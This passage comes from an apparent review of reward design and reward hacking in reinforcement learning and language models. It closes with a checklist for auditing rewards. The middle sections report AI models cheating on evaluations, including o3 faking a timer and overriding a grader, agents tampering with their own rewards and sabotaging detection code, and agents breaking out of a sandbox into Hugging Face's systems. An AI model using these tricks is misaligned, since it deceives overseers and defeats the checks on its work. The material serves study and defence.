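### A penalty for hiding dirt

A better form of shaping would not have helped the agent that learned to hide dirt under rugs, because its reward measured the wrong thing. Osei also tested a remedy by training a second agent on the same sensor count, but with a penalty of 2 points each time it covered dirt and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. The penalty for hiding a patch was now larger than the 1 point the agent gained on the sensor.

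The second agent ended with the same sensor count as the first, but it used no rugs and delivered two of the four patches.

Osei also proves that in this world the rise in the sensor count always equals the number of patches delivered plus the number of penalised acts. For the second agent, the count rose by 3, with 2 patches delivered and 1 penalised act. The agent used no rugs, so the penalised act must have involved a patch that it picked up and never delivered. Osei's own figures therefore contradict the paper's claim that the agent no longer abandons dirt.

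The same equation limits what we can learn from the remedy. Subtracting the penalised acts from the rise in the sensor count gives the number of deliveries, which is the true objective. A designer who can detect every rug and every undelivered patch can therefore calculate that number and does not need the proxy. The problem is harder when nobody has listed the tricks in advance.

Besides the penalty, the second agent had 800 training episodes instead of 500, and half of each batch of its training data came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's deliveries fell back towards those of the first agent even though the penalty was still in place. We would need separate runs with only the penalty and only the demonstrations to know how much each contributed.

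### Partial credit for language models

*WorkForceAgent-R1* (2025) compared three rewards for a language model that operates web pages. The sparse reward gave credit only for a correct action in the correct format. The dense reward gave credit according to how closely the model's text resembled the correct action. The mixed reward required the right type of action but gave partial credit for the details.

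Both versions with partial credit led to gaming. Under the dense reward, the average reward quickly reached nearly 0.6 and then fluctuated sharply, while the responses shrank to almost nothing. The model had learned to repeat the most common action in its prompts, a click on a particular element, because this usually resembled the right answer closely enough to earn some reward. Under the mixed reward, the model kept writing actions after the marker that was supposed to end its list.

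Partial credit does not always hurt performance. *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) trained models to put the pieces of a document back in order. One reward gave credit for a partly correct order, and the other gave 1 point for a perfect order and 0 otherwise. On a test of how well models handle long texts, the two rewards gave similar results for a Llama model, but the all-or-nothing reward did much worse for a Qwen model. The paper's suggested explanation is that perfect answers were so rare that training became unstable. The comparison did not check whether the models gamed either reward.

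These two tasks give partial credit for different things. A model that puts half the pieces in order has done part of the job, but a command that clicks the wrong button achieves nothing, however similar its text is to the right command.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared two rewards for programming tasks, one given for each test passed and the other given only for passing every test. It found no statistically significant difference in gaming between them.

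### Rewards for each step of reasoning

In process supervision, another model often scores each step, and in several experiments language models learned to earn high scores without reasoning well.

Repetition is a common way to exploit dense rewards. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) trained models with two existing kinds of step-scoring model. The rewards rose quickly, but the answers filled up with repeated text and became less accurate. The paper's own method ties each step's score closely to the final result. Models trained with it did not show the same decline, although they still received a reward for each step. The method's developers ran this comparison themselves, so an independent replication would make it more convincing.

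*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes two such loopholes. The model wrote critiques, and its process reward depended on how well they matched critiques by people. At first the reward counted how many of the human points the model covered, so the model wrote far too many critiques. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalises irrelevant points, but late in a longer training run the model began repeating identical critiques. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the judge to check for repetition first. These are informal notes without figures, but they show that a sensible correction can leave a loophole open.

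Other ways of calculating the reward encourage a model to write too few steps. *Stop Summation* (2025), which proposes scoring an attempt by its worst step instead of the sum, reports models that learned to put everything into one very long step. This happened when the researchers subtracted the average reward per step in other attempts from each step's reward. If that average were 0.1 points, for example, a ten-step solution would lose 1 point and a one-step solution only 0.1. The model gained by not dividing its work into steps, which left the judge with no separate steps to check. In other cases, the model produced no real steps and still scored highly. When the researchers doubled the weight of the process rewards in another run, training collapsed at training step 365, with a sharp drop in reward and accuracy.

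In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tested whether step rewards are more useful at the start of training. They trained a language model to edit film trailers with software tools, a job that can take more than 60 turns. One version received a reward only for the finished edit. A second also received step rewards from a judge throughout training. In a third, the step rewards had the same weight for the first 20 of the 50 training updates, then faded and stopped after 30.

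The step rewards helped at first, as the model used its tools better and looked at the footage more often. But when they continued at full weight, the model began to reason at excessive length and make redundant tool calls. Its step scores kept rising while it finished fewer tasks and its outcome scores fell. By the end of training, it scored lower than the version with no step rewards on three of the four task types.

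Fading out the step rewards prevented most of this damage and kept the early gains. The average score was 0.447, compared with 0.413 with outcome rewards only and 0.284 before training. The benefit was largest on the longest type of task, where the score was 0.293, compared with 0.201 with outcome rewards only. On the shorter tasks, outcome rewards alone did about as well.

Zhao and colleagues tested each trained model four times on every task, but this doesn't show how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. For the longest tasks, the outcome score came entirely from the same AI judge that had supplied the outcome reward in training, so some of the improvement could reflect that judge's preferences.

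### Whether frequency or form matters more

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) varied the properties of reward functions in controlled experiments. They found that the density of a reward and how closely it matched the true objective both significantly affected how often agents gamed it.

However, the measurement is questionable because it relied on automatic detectors. When experts checked a sample of episodes, about a fifth of those that the detectors had flagged were not gaming. One detector treats sudden jumps in reward as a warning sign. A reward that comes only at the end of an episode is a sudden jump, so the detectors may have raised more false alarms for sparse rewards.

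The maze study is a cleaner test. The straight-line potential and the one-sided bonus use the same distance and both reward progress, but only the potential deducts points when the agent moves away again. With the wider view, 17 of 20 agents learned with the potential and none learned with the bonus. On both tasks, this difference affected learning more than adding either distance potential to the sparse reward did.

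The language-model experiments fit the same pattern. Models exploited partial credit by writing text that merely looked right, and they raised their step scores by repeating themselves. These problems were much smaller when the step scores depended closely on the final result or faded out during training. Both remedies kept frequent rewards for at least part of training.

The form of the reward therefore seems to matter more than its density. A frequent reward is dangerous when an agent can keep collecting it without getting closer to the goal. Leaving out such rewards removes that danger, so the argument for minimal rewards is partly correct. But a minimal reward can make the task too hard to learn, and a well-designed dense reward can solve that problem without creating a loop the agent can exploit.

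Most of these experiments would not detect a flaw in the final result itself. The reasoning studies count a correct answer as a success even when the model reached it by a bad method, and the study of reward designers likewise treated the plainest reward as correct. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewarding only final answers teaches models to guess and then verify, because a lucky guess receives the same reward as a derivation. The paper calls a controlled training experiment the natural next step. Such an experiment would have to judge the reasoning separately from the answer.

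## Observations of language models in training and use

Language models that write code and use software tools also exploit loopholes in the checks on their work. Unlike the game-playing agents, they can often explain what the user wanted.

### A reward that is nearly minimal

Much of the training that makes language models good at mathematics and code uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model for outcomes. In mathematics, a program compares the model's answer with a stored one. In coding, it runs a set of tests on the model's code. This kind of reward is close to minimal, so cases where models game it are directly relevant to the claim that minimal rewards leave less room for loopholes.

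A model can't earn this reward by repeating an easy step, but it may still be able to exploit the check or the computer that runs it. Tests cover only some possible inputs, so a program that stores the expected outputs can pass. A model that can edit files may also be able to edit the tests. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built *EvilGenie*, a benchmark of programming problems where a model can do either. They found that a second language model, acting as a judge, was highly effective at spotting clear cases of gaming. Extra tests that the model never saw, which seem the obvious way to catch stored answers, added very little.

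Language models also game some of the older test worlds. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rewrote the AI Safety Gridworlds, which include the simplified boat race, as text tasks. Without training the models on these tasks, they found specification gaming in both frontier and mid-sized models.

### How o3 cheated on METR's tests

One of the most detailed public accounts of reward hacking by language models is *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. The report mostly concerns o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025.

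In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring code timed the program and compared its output with a known correct answer. o3's program searched the scoring code's working data for the correct answer and returned it. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the processor to finish, so it seemed to take almost no time to run. In a programming-contest task, o3 replaced the function that marks solutions with one that always reported success, then submitted a trivial program. Everitt and colleagues would count replacing the marking function as reward tampering if the score had been a training reward.

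In METR's tests, o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30 percent. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

Many HCAST tasks are scored pass or fail, while RE-Bench scores can keep rising. Comparing the two sets doesn't establish that pass-or-fail scoring discourages gaming, because they also differ in other ways. METR notes that o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench tasks, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and o3 acted through different software in the two sets.

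METR also searched the two sets differently. For RE-Bench, it looked for unusually high scores and then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating. For HCAST, another model flagged suspicious runs for people to review. When METR tried both methods on runs by an older model, it found five cases in total, but only two were found by both methods. The true rates could therefore be considerably higher than the reported ones.

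### When the model knows what the user wants

METR contrasts o3 with the CoastRunners agent, which had no concept of a race and so couldn't have recognized that its behavior was unintended. After o3 planned to use the stolen answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

Instructing the model not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, barely helped. METR added instructions like these to one task and ran each version 20 times. The model still planned to cheat in most runs, including 14 of 20 when the prompt said the task would help scientists with research that had real-world consequences. METR also paid people to attempt its tasks, with more money for higher scores, and knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. However, people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

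These results make it less likely that o3 cheated because it had misunderstood the task. But METR says the model may have interpreted the tests as puzzles in which unconventional solutions were welcome, and on some tasks o3 consistently maintained that its actions were what the user intended. An independent check, *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, compared five models in four scenarios adapted partly from METR's work. It also found that o3 gamed its tasks by far the most, often despite instructions not to, but the results were sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

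### Rates in 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that every model it had checked for cheating sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to find a "flag", a hidden string of letters and numbers, by breaking into a simulated system. The flag is the same however the model gets it, so the score doesn't show whether the model solved the task as intended or copied a solution off the internet. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes models searching online for solutions, attacking systems outside the test and probing the testing software for the answer.

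Britain's AISI tested five models, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* gives a rate of 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the model it used to detect cheating could miss cases.

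AISI found that more capable models did not try to cheat more often. This complicates but doesn't refute the claim that stronger optimisers find more loopholes. Pan and colleagues measured what happened as agents became better at maximising a flawed reward, whereas AISI counted attempts, including failed ones. AISI infers that the details of a model's training matter as well as its ability. It also warns that a more capable model could do more damage, or be harder to catch, even if it cheats no more often.

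The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the records of its past evaluations and found that models had sometimes cheated successfully. Some had looked up walkthroughs online. Others had crashed a server when the task was to exploit a particular weakness in it.

In December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less often than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. For 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results from the same test.

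| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

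The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be chance, but the order near the top is uncertain. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The table compares rival models and doesn't show a trend over time. The fall from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is encouraging, but showing that cheating has declined since o3 would require running the older models on the same scenarios. Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

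Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, so the rates measure more than how often models trick a scorer. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using. *Inverse Reward Design* would call this a negative side effect, like the robot's drive through the lava.

### Why the rates disagree

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 had the same rate in Gray Swan's test but differed widely in another. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blogger writing as peralice (2026) reports results from an unfinished benchmark of "honeypots", tasks that offer the model a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent.

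The same blogger, peralice, added one line to a honeypot prompt to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. If they hold up, a low rate in any test could be partly due to the model recognising the test. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, but a model could still guess that it is being tested.

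The cheating was also hard to see. At first the blogger thought the automatic graders had wrongly flagged honest runs, because Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions sounded right. But the code used different numbers from the ones in the descriptions. When AISI asked the models it tested about their own cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

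*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in its tasks so that a program, rather than a judge, can detect when a model has used one. The count is therefore reliable for the planted loopholes, but a model may also find others.

How often a model cheats can depend more on its surroundings than on which model it is. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. A model's cheating rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the model had been told and shown.

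### From small cheats to wider misbehaviour

A model that fakes a test result usually does limited damage. METR called the cheating it saw in 2025 "relatively benign" because the model described its tricks openly and the resulting programs tended to fail obviously. But learning to cheat on tests may also change how a model behaves elsewhere, which would be more serious. This possibility is the strongest reason to connect harmless-looking loopholes with danger, because it doesn't require the loophole itself to do harm.

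Anthropic tested the idea in the 2024 experiment mentioned earlier, where language models trained on increasingly gameable tasks rewrote their own reward functions. The first task rewarded the models for agreeing with a user's political views, and a later one rewarded them for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. Finally, the researchers gave the models access to a copy of the code that calculated their reward, but never trained them to change it.

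According to Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), the model tampered with the reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid what it had done in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. Training the model to be harmless as well made no significant difference. Training it not to flatter users greatly reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

The setup was artificial, in that the researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training and gave it a private space for planning. Anthropic made no claim about how models in everyday use would behave.

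A second Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), used coding tasks from the company's real training. The researchers began with a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning. They told it about ways to cheat on such tasks, either in the prompt or through extra training documents, and then trained it on tasks they knew allowed those cheats. One cheat was to make the program quit early with a success signal, so that the tests seemed to have passed.

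The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it began to do worse on tests of other kinds of misbehaviour, which it had not been trained to do. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of runs. When they asked about its goals, about half the time its private reasoning involved pretending to be well-behaved.

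After ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The researchers got better results by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, a method they call inoculation prompting. The model still cheated in nearly every run, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent.

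The reward function and the cheat were the same with and without this instruction, so a flawed reward can't fully explain the wider misbehaviour. The model seems to have learned different things depending on whether cheating was presented as forbidden. The result fits Turner's advice to ask what each reward will reinforce.

The researchers chose vulnerable tasks and taught the model how to cheat on them. The study therefore shows that cheating on real training tasks can lead to worse behaviour, but not how often this happens when developers are trying to prevent it.

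Some later, separate work also suggests that learning to cheat in training can lead to more serious misbehaviour. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* trained models on examples of low-harm reward hacking, without using a reward. The models then gamed tasks in which doing so required causing serious harm and evading oversight. The study describes this as "some evidence" and cautions that the models' awareness of being tested may have played a role. Faisal reports that Anthropic research from August 2026 again found cheating in training followed by more serious misbehaviour.

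Cheating can also carry over to new problems without any training. Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. This spread is narrower than the sabotage in Anthropic's study, because the agents were still cheating on tasks.

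METR warns that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, they reward cheating the monitor can't detect. It prefers to use the monitor's findings to fix loopholes in the scoring code.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI didn't direct the attack, and didn't learn that its agents were responsible until about a week after the break-in.

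The agents' written reasoning makes their immediate motive fairly clear. Independent investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. The investigators concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked and trick it into accepting those answers as legitimate (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

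The agents had read that the scorer also checked whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's own version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores. The case shows that agents may try to get around a check on their method, which supporters of process supervision might recommend. It also shows that agents may act on mistaken beliefs about a scoring rule.

The reason the agents had become inclined to go so far is less certain. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI says "may have contributed" to the incident. To establish that, someone would need to compare the model with one trained the same way but without the reinforced cheating.

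The difficulty of the tasks was another likely factor. Before the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI also found that agents tried riskier strategies as they spent more effort on reasoning. The misconfigured test that AISI ran by accident was impossible to solve, and the model persisted until it was running code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. No damage resulted. In both cases, the agents had a reason to keep looking for loopholes because they could rarely or never succeed honestly.

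Outsiders could check only part of this account. OpenAI asked the independent investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, and Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it had given the agents. Before the reports appeared, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, suspected that the key fact was the model still being in training. OpenAI's later account partly supports this. The break-in took place during an evaluation, but the agents had begun to communicate without permission and reach the internet during training runs in May and June.

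### What outsiders can't trace

In the bicycle and brick-stacking cases, the researchers could identify the term in the reward that the agent had exploited. Outsiders usually can't do this for a language model, because developers rarely publish the rewards they train on. METR says that o3 received no reward for its scores on METR's tests. It infers that the model had learned to cheat in training, where similar tasks did carry a reward, and then did the same in the tests. This inference is plausible, but it doesn't identify the training tasks or their flaws.

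We also don't know how common gaming is in ordinary use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about AI agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. An automatic classifier labelled 217 of its 3,607 reports as reward hacking, 45 as tampering with tests and 1,566 as "overeagerness". The classifier rated about 41 percent of all the reports as involving no real damage and 3.4 percent as severe. The reports are unverified and, like the catalogues of game cases, can't be used to calculate how often gaming happens.

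These observations therefore count against the strong version of the case for minimal rewards. Models have often gamed checks of only the final result by exploiting the tests, the stored answers or the scoring code. But the evaluations don't show whether the same models would have cheated more or less after training on a denser reward, because outsiders can't change only the reward and keep the rest of a company's training the same. The closest evidence is still Wong and colleagues' comparison of two programming rewards, which found no significant difference in gaming.

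## How designers can find loopholes in advance

Many academic papers publish their reward functions, and a reader can look for loopholes in them without training anything. Knox, Allievi and colleagues did this for self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). More recent audits have tested the checks that decide whether a language model has completed a task. The findings suggest a procedure that a designer can mostly carry out before training.

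### An audit of driving rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they had found at a leading robotics or machine-learning venue. They studied ten in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time steps and rules for ending an episode, so they asked the other nine papers' authors for the missing details. They then applied eight "sanity checks". Failing any of the first four means the reward has a fault, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

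| Check | What the audit found |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of an outcome? | 13 of 19 clearly did, and 2 more arguably did |
| Does a drive that ends in a crash earn less than staying parked? | 7 of 9 failed |
| Does the reward accept too high a risk of crashing? | 9 of 9 failed |
| Has a trained agent found a loophole? | One mild case |
| Does the reward leave out something that matters? | No count |
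| Does it count the same outcome twice? | No count |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 who described their process |
| Does the paper leave out part of the task description? | 9 of 10 |

Some reward functions gave points for steering straight, staying in the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. These habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. The mild loophole arose in the same way, when a car in a racing game kept to the centre of the track, as its reward encouraged, and missed the best racing line.

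The second check compares two imaginary drives, one in which the car drives well but crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives a simple example in which each stretch of road earns 1 point and a crash subtracts 1. A car that covers four stretches and then crashes earns 3 points, while a parked car earns 0. One of the published rewards gives up to 1 point per step for speed and subtracts 10 for a collision, so ten steps at full speed make up for a crash.

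Two of the nine rewards scored the parked car higher, but both failed the third check, which calculates how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. One of them gives 1 point for getting through an intersection and subtracts 10 for a collision. If we ignore its small penalty for each step, trying to cross scores better than staying parked as long as the car succeeds more than ten times for every crash. Even under the strictest reward, driving would score better than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the audit's rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17.

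A designer might keep the collision penalty low because an agent that still drives badly could respond to a heavy penalty by never moving. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest deciding on the right penalty first, then starting training with a smaller one and raising it as the agent improves. The final reward then reflects the designer's real tolerance for risk.

The audit shows which behaviour the rewards favoured, but it doesn't show how the trained cars drove. It also relied on the reviewers' judgement about what counted as rewarding a way of driving. But the crash comparison takes only a few lines of arithmetic, and most of the designers evidently hadn't done it. Practice may not have changed much since. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that researchers on autonomous driving still gave too little attention to reward design.

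### Audits of success checks

A reward for the final result is only as good as the check on that result. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked three leading language models to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks. The models found exploits in 409 of them, or 22 percent, without seeing the code that checked their work.

The number of loopholes found depends on which model searches for them. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had one model write faulty bug fixes that would still pass the tests. It succeeded on 22.4 percent of 49 tasks, and a stronger model succeeded on 57.8 percent of the same tasks. A fix counted as faulty if it behaved differently from the reference fix on any input that Rajan tried, and some of those differences may be harmless. If only differences on inputs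 described in the task are counted, the stronger model's rate falls to 21.8 percent.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) audited 147 environments while training teams of language-model agents in them. In 60 of the environments, the agents could see some form of the reference answer, most often in the feedback on a failed attempt. In 16, they could earn much of the score by always giving the same answer.

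Published rewards for simulated robots have faults too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined rewards for making a humanoid walk and crawl. Of 67 trained policies, nine scored above 75 percent, and two raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-written policies scored about as well, although one hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place. Both raters were authors of the paper, but few people would accept rocking in place as walking.

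### A procedure for checking a reward

A designer can do the first three checks below with a calculator or a short script. The fourth needs a working environment but no training.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| List every payment and ask whether the agent can collect it again | Profitable loops | Exploits that pay once |
| Rank some good and bad episodes, then compare their returns | Wrong weights and missing penalties | Behaviour that nobody put on the list |
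| Calculate the return for doing nothing, looping and ending early | Rewards that favour idling or quitting | Exploits that take skill |
| Attack the success check and the simulator | Checks that accept bad results | Weaknesses the attacker can't find |
| Keep a separate measure of performance out of training | A reward that rises while performance falls | Faults that both measures share |
| Train a strong agent early and watch recordings | Some exploits that nobody predicted | Exploits that need more training or don't show on screen |

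If an agent can earn the same reward twice, the designer can give it only once per item or replace it with a potential, which takes back the points when the agent undoes its progress. A less strict option is to reduce the reward each time. *PROBE* (2026), which trains a language model to check whether other agents have followed a set of policies, gives smaller rewards for further findings about the same policy. Rewarding each item only once doesn't help if the agent can easily produce new items. For example, the Pokémon agent that was rewarded for new screens could get them from animated water and flowers.

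A designer can rank several episodes, including bad ones, in order of preference and check whether their returns give the same order. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turns this comparison into a score. Suppose a safe drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A policy that arrives safely 90 percent of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is more than staying parked earns. A person would probably rather stay parked. The three outcomes and the policy make six pairs, and the returns match the person's ranking on five of them. When there are no ties, the score is the number of matches minus mismatches, divided by the number of pairs, which here is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

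Muslimani and colleagues tested the score on the food-and-water task for which many of Booth and colleagues' participants had written faulty rewards. Eleven practitioners repeatedly chose between two rewards, and they picked the one that trained better agents 65 percent of the time when they saw only the rewards and 93 percent when they also saw the scores. The comparison favors the method, because the ranking came from the true objective, not from a person who might make mistakes, and the time needed to produce a ranking didn't count. Scores based on 12 episodes closely matched scores based on 1,200, but this was in a grid of 16 squares. If all the episodes come from one part of a task, the score doesn't cover the rest. The researchers varied the episodes by using agents partly trained on different rewards.

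Designers can test a reward function with trivial policies, such as doing nothing or giving the same answer every time, which should earn about zero. In one environment that Zarov and colleagues audited, agents had to write a program that runs code in a format called WebAssembly. A program that printed "error" for every input earned 75 percent of the best honest program's score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score.

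Designers can also check how much reward random guessing would earn. In another environment, agents had to tell valid cryptographic data from invalid data, and their reward was the share of valid cases they got right multiplied by the share of invalid cases they got right. An agent that always answers "valid" earns 1 × 0 = 0, but one that flips a coin earns 0.5 × 0.5, a quarter of the full reward. The usual correction is to add the two shares and subtract 1, so that both strategies earn 0 and a perfect program still earns 1.

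The designer should repeat these calculations with the discount factor used in training. Knox recommends working out how long a reward takes to lose 90 percent of its value. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, this takes about 23 seconds at γ = 0.99, so a crash a minute away has almost no effect on the return.

The success check and the simulator are both part of the specification, and a designer can test them directly. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) feeds test inputs to the checking program to find its bugs before training. *Gaia2* (2026) starts with a series of actions that the checker should accept and creates altered versions, some with changes that matter and some with changes that don't. A good checker rejects only the versions with changes that matter.

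Designers can also have an AI agent look for exploits. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports repairing its coding environments until a dedicated "hack agent" could find no more exploits. That is a sensible place to stop, but Rajan's results suggest that a stronger agent might have found more.

A repair can also make the check reject honest work. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the faulty fixes, and 61.9 percent of those tests rejected the reference fix. Zeng and colleagues therefore accept a repair only if known honest solutions still pass and a fresh agent can still solve the task. After they alternated attacks and repairs on 102 tasks, Claude Opus 5's rate of successful cheating fell from 69.9 to 12.1 percent of attempts. Its pass rate when it worked normally fell only slightly, from 93.1 to 91.2 percent.

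Designers can check for loopholes with a measure separate from the reward, but if they tune the reward until that measure looks good, it becomes a target as well. *PROBE*'s developers chose among versions of their reward by watching for loops and other odd behaviour in training, and never used the final test episodes to choose. Knox suggests keeping any shaping reward in a separate function and plotting the return with and without it. If only the return with shaping rises, the agent is learning to collect the shaping reward. A separate measure doesn't help if it has the same flaw as the reward. In NetHack, a success rate based on the faulty Oracle check counted the hallucination trick as a success.

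**Watching what agents do.** The score curve looks best when an exploit is working, so *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises saving every training episode in full, with each part of the reward recorded separately. Designers can't watch every episode, so they need a way to choose. Zarov and colleagues looked at the three best sessions in each environment and at any large group of sessions with exactly the same score. Identical scores often meant that a constant answer was earning points. Training a strong agent early matters because weaker ones may show no sign of the problem. In the traffic simulation, only the larger networks left cars waiting on the slip road.

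### Redesigning a boat race

An invented boat race, loosely based on CoastRunners, shows how the checks work together. The designer wants the boat to finish as quickly as possible. An episode lasts at most 300 steps and ends early if the boat finishes or is wrecked. In a normal race, the boat finishes in 200 steps and hits 20 targets. After 60 steps and 6 targets, it passes a lagoon with three more targets. It can circle there, hitting all three on each 15-step lap, and they reappear in time for the next lap.

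The designer starts with 10 points per target. The first check reveals the problem, because all the points come from targets and the lagoon targets reappear. To see how much this matters, the designer writes down five episodes and calculates their undiscounted returns under this reward and four possible replacements.

| Episode | 10 per target | 10 per target, plus 300 for finishing | 10 per target, once each | −1 per step | −1 per step, but −400 in all for a wreck |
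|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and finish on step 200 | 200 | 500 | 200 | −200 | −200 |
| Circle until time runs out | 540 | 540 | 90 | −300 | −300 |
| Circle for six laps, then finish on step 290 | 380 | 680 | 230 | −290 | −290 |
| Stay at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | −300 | −300 |
| Wreck the boat on step 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | −20 | −400 |

With the first reward, circling earns 540 points and racing earns 200. If the designer adds a bonus for finishing, the boat does best by circling for six laps and finishing just before time runs out. A bigger bonus wouldn't help, because the boat gets it however late it finishes.

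Rewarding each target only once stops the boat from repeating laps of the lagoon. But the boat still gains 30 points by going round once, and it loses no points for being slow. The reward still depends on hitting targets, though the designer wants the boat to finish quickly.

The fourth reward gives no points for targets and subtracts 1 point per step. It ranks the first four episodes sensibly but gives the best return to a boat that wrecks itself immediately, because wrecking stops the deductions. A designer who compared only racing and circling would miss this. In the last column, a wreck brings the total to −400 no matter when it happens, which corrects the ranking.

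The designer can then check how much risk the reward accepts. Suppose a more dangerous line would let the boat finish in 180 steps. If p is the chance of a wreck, the expected return is

−180(1 − p) − 400p

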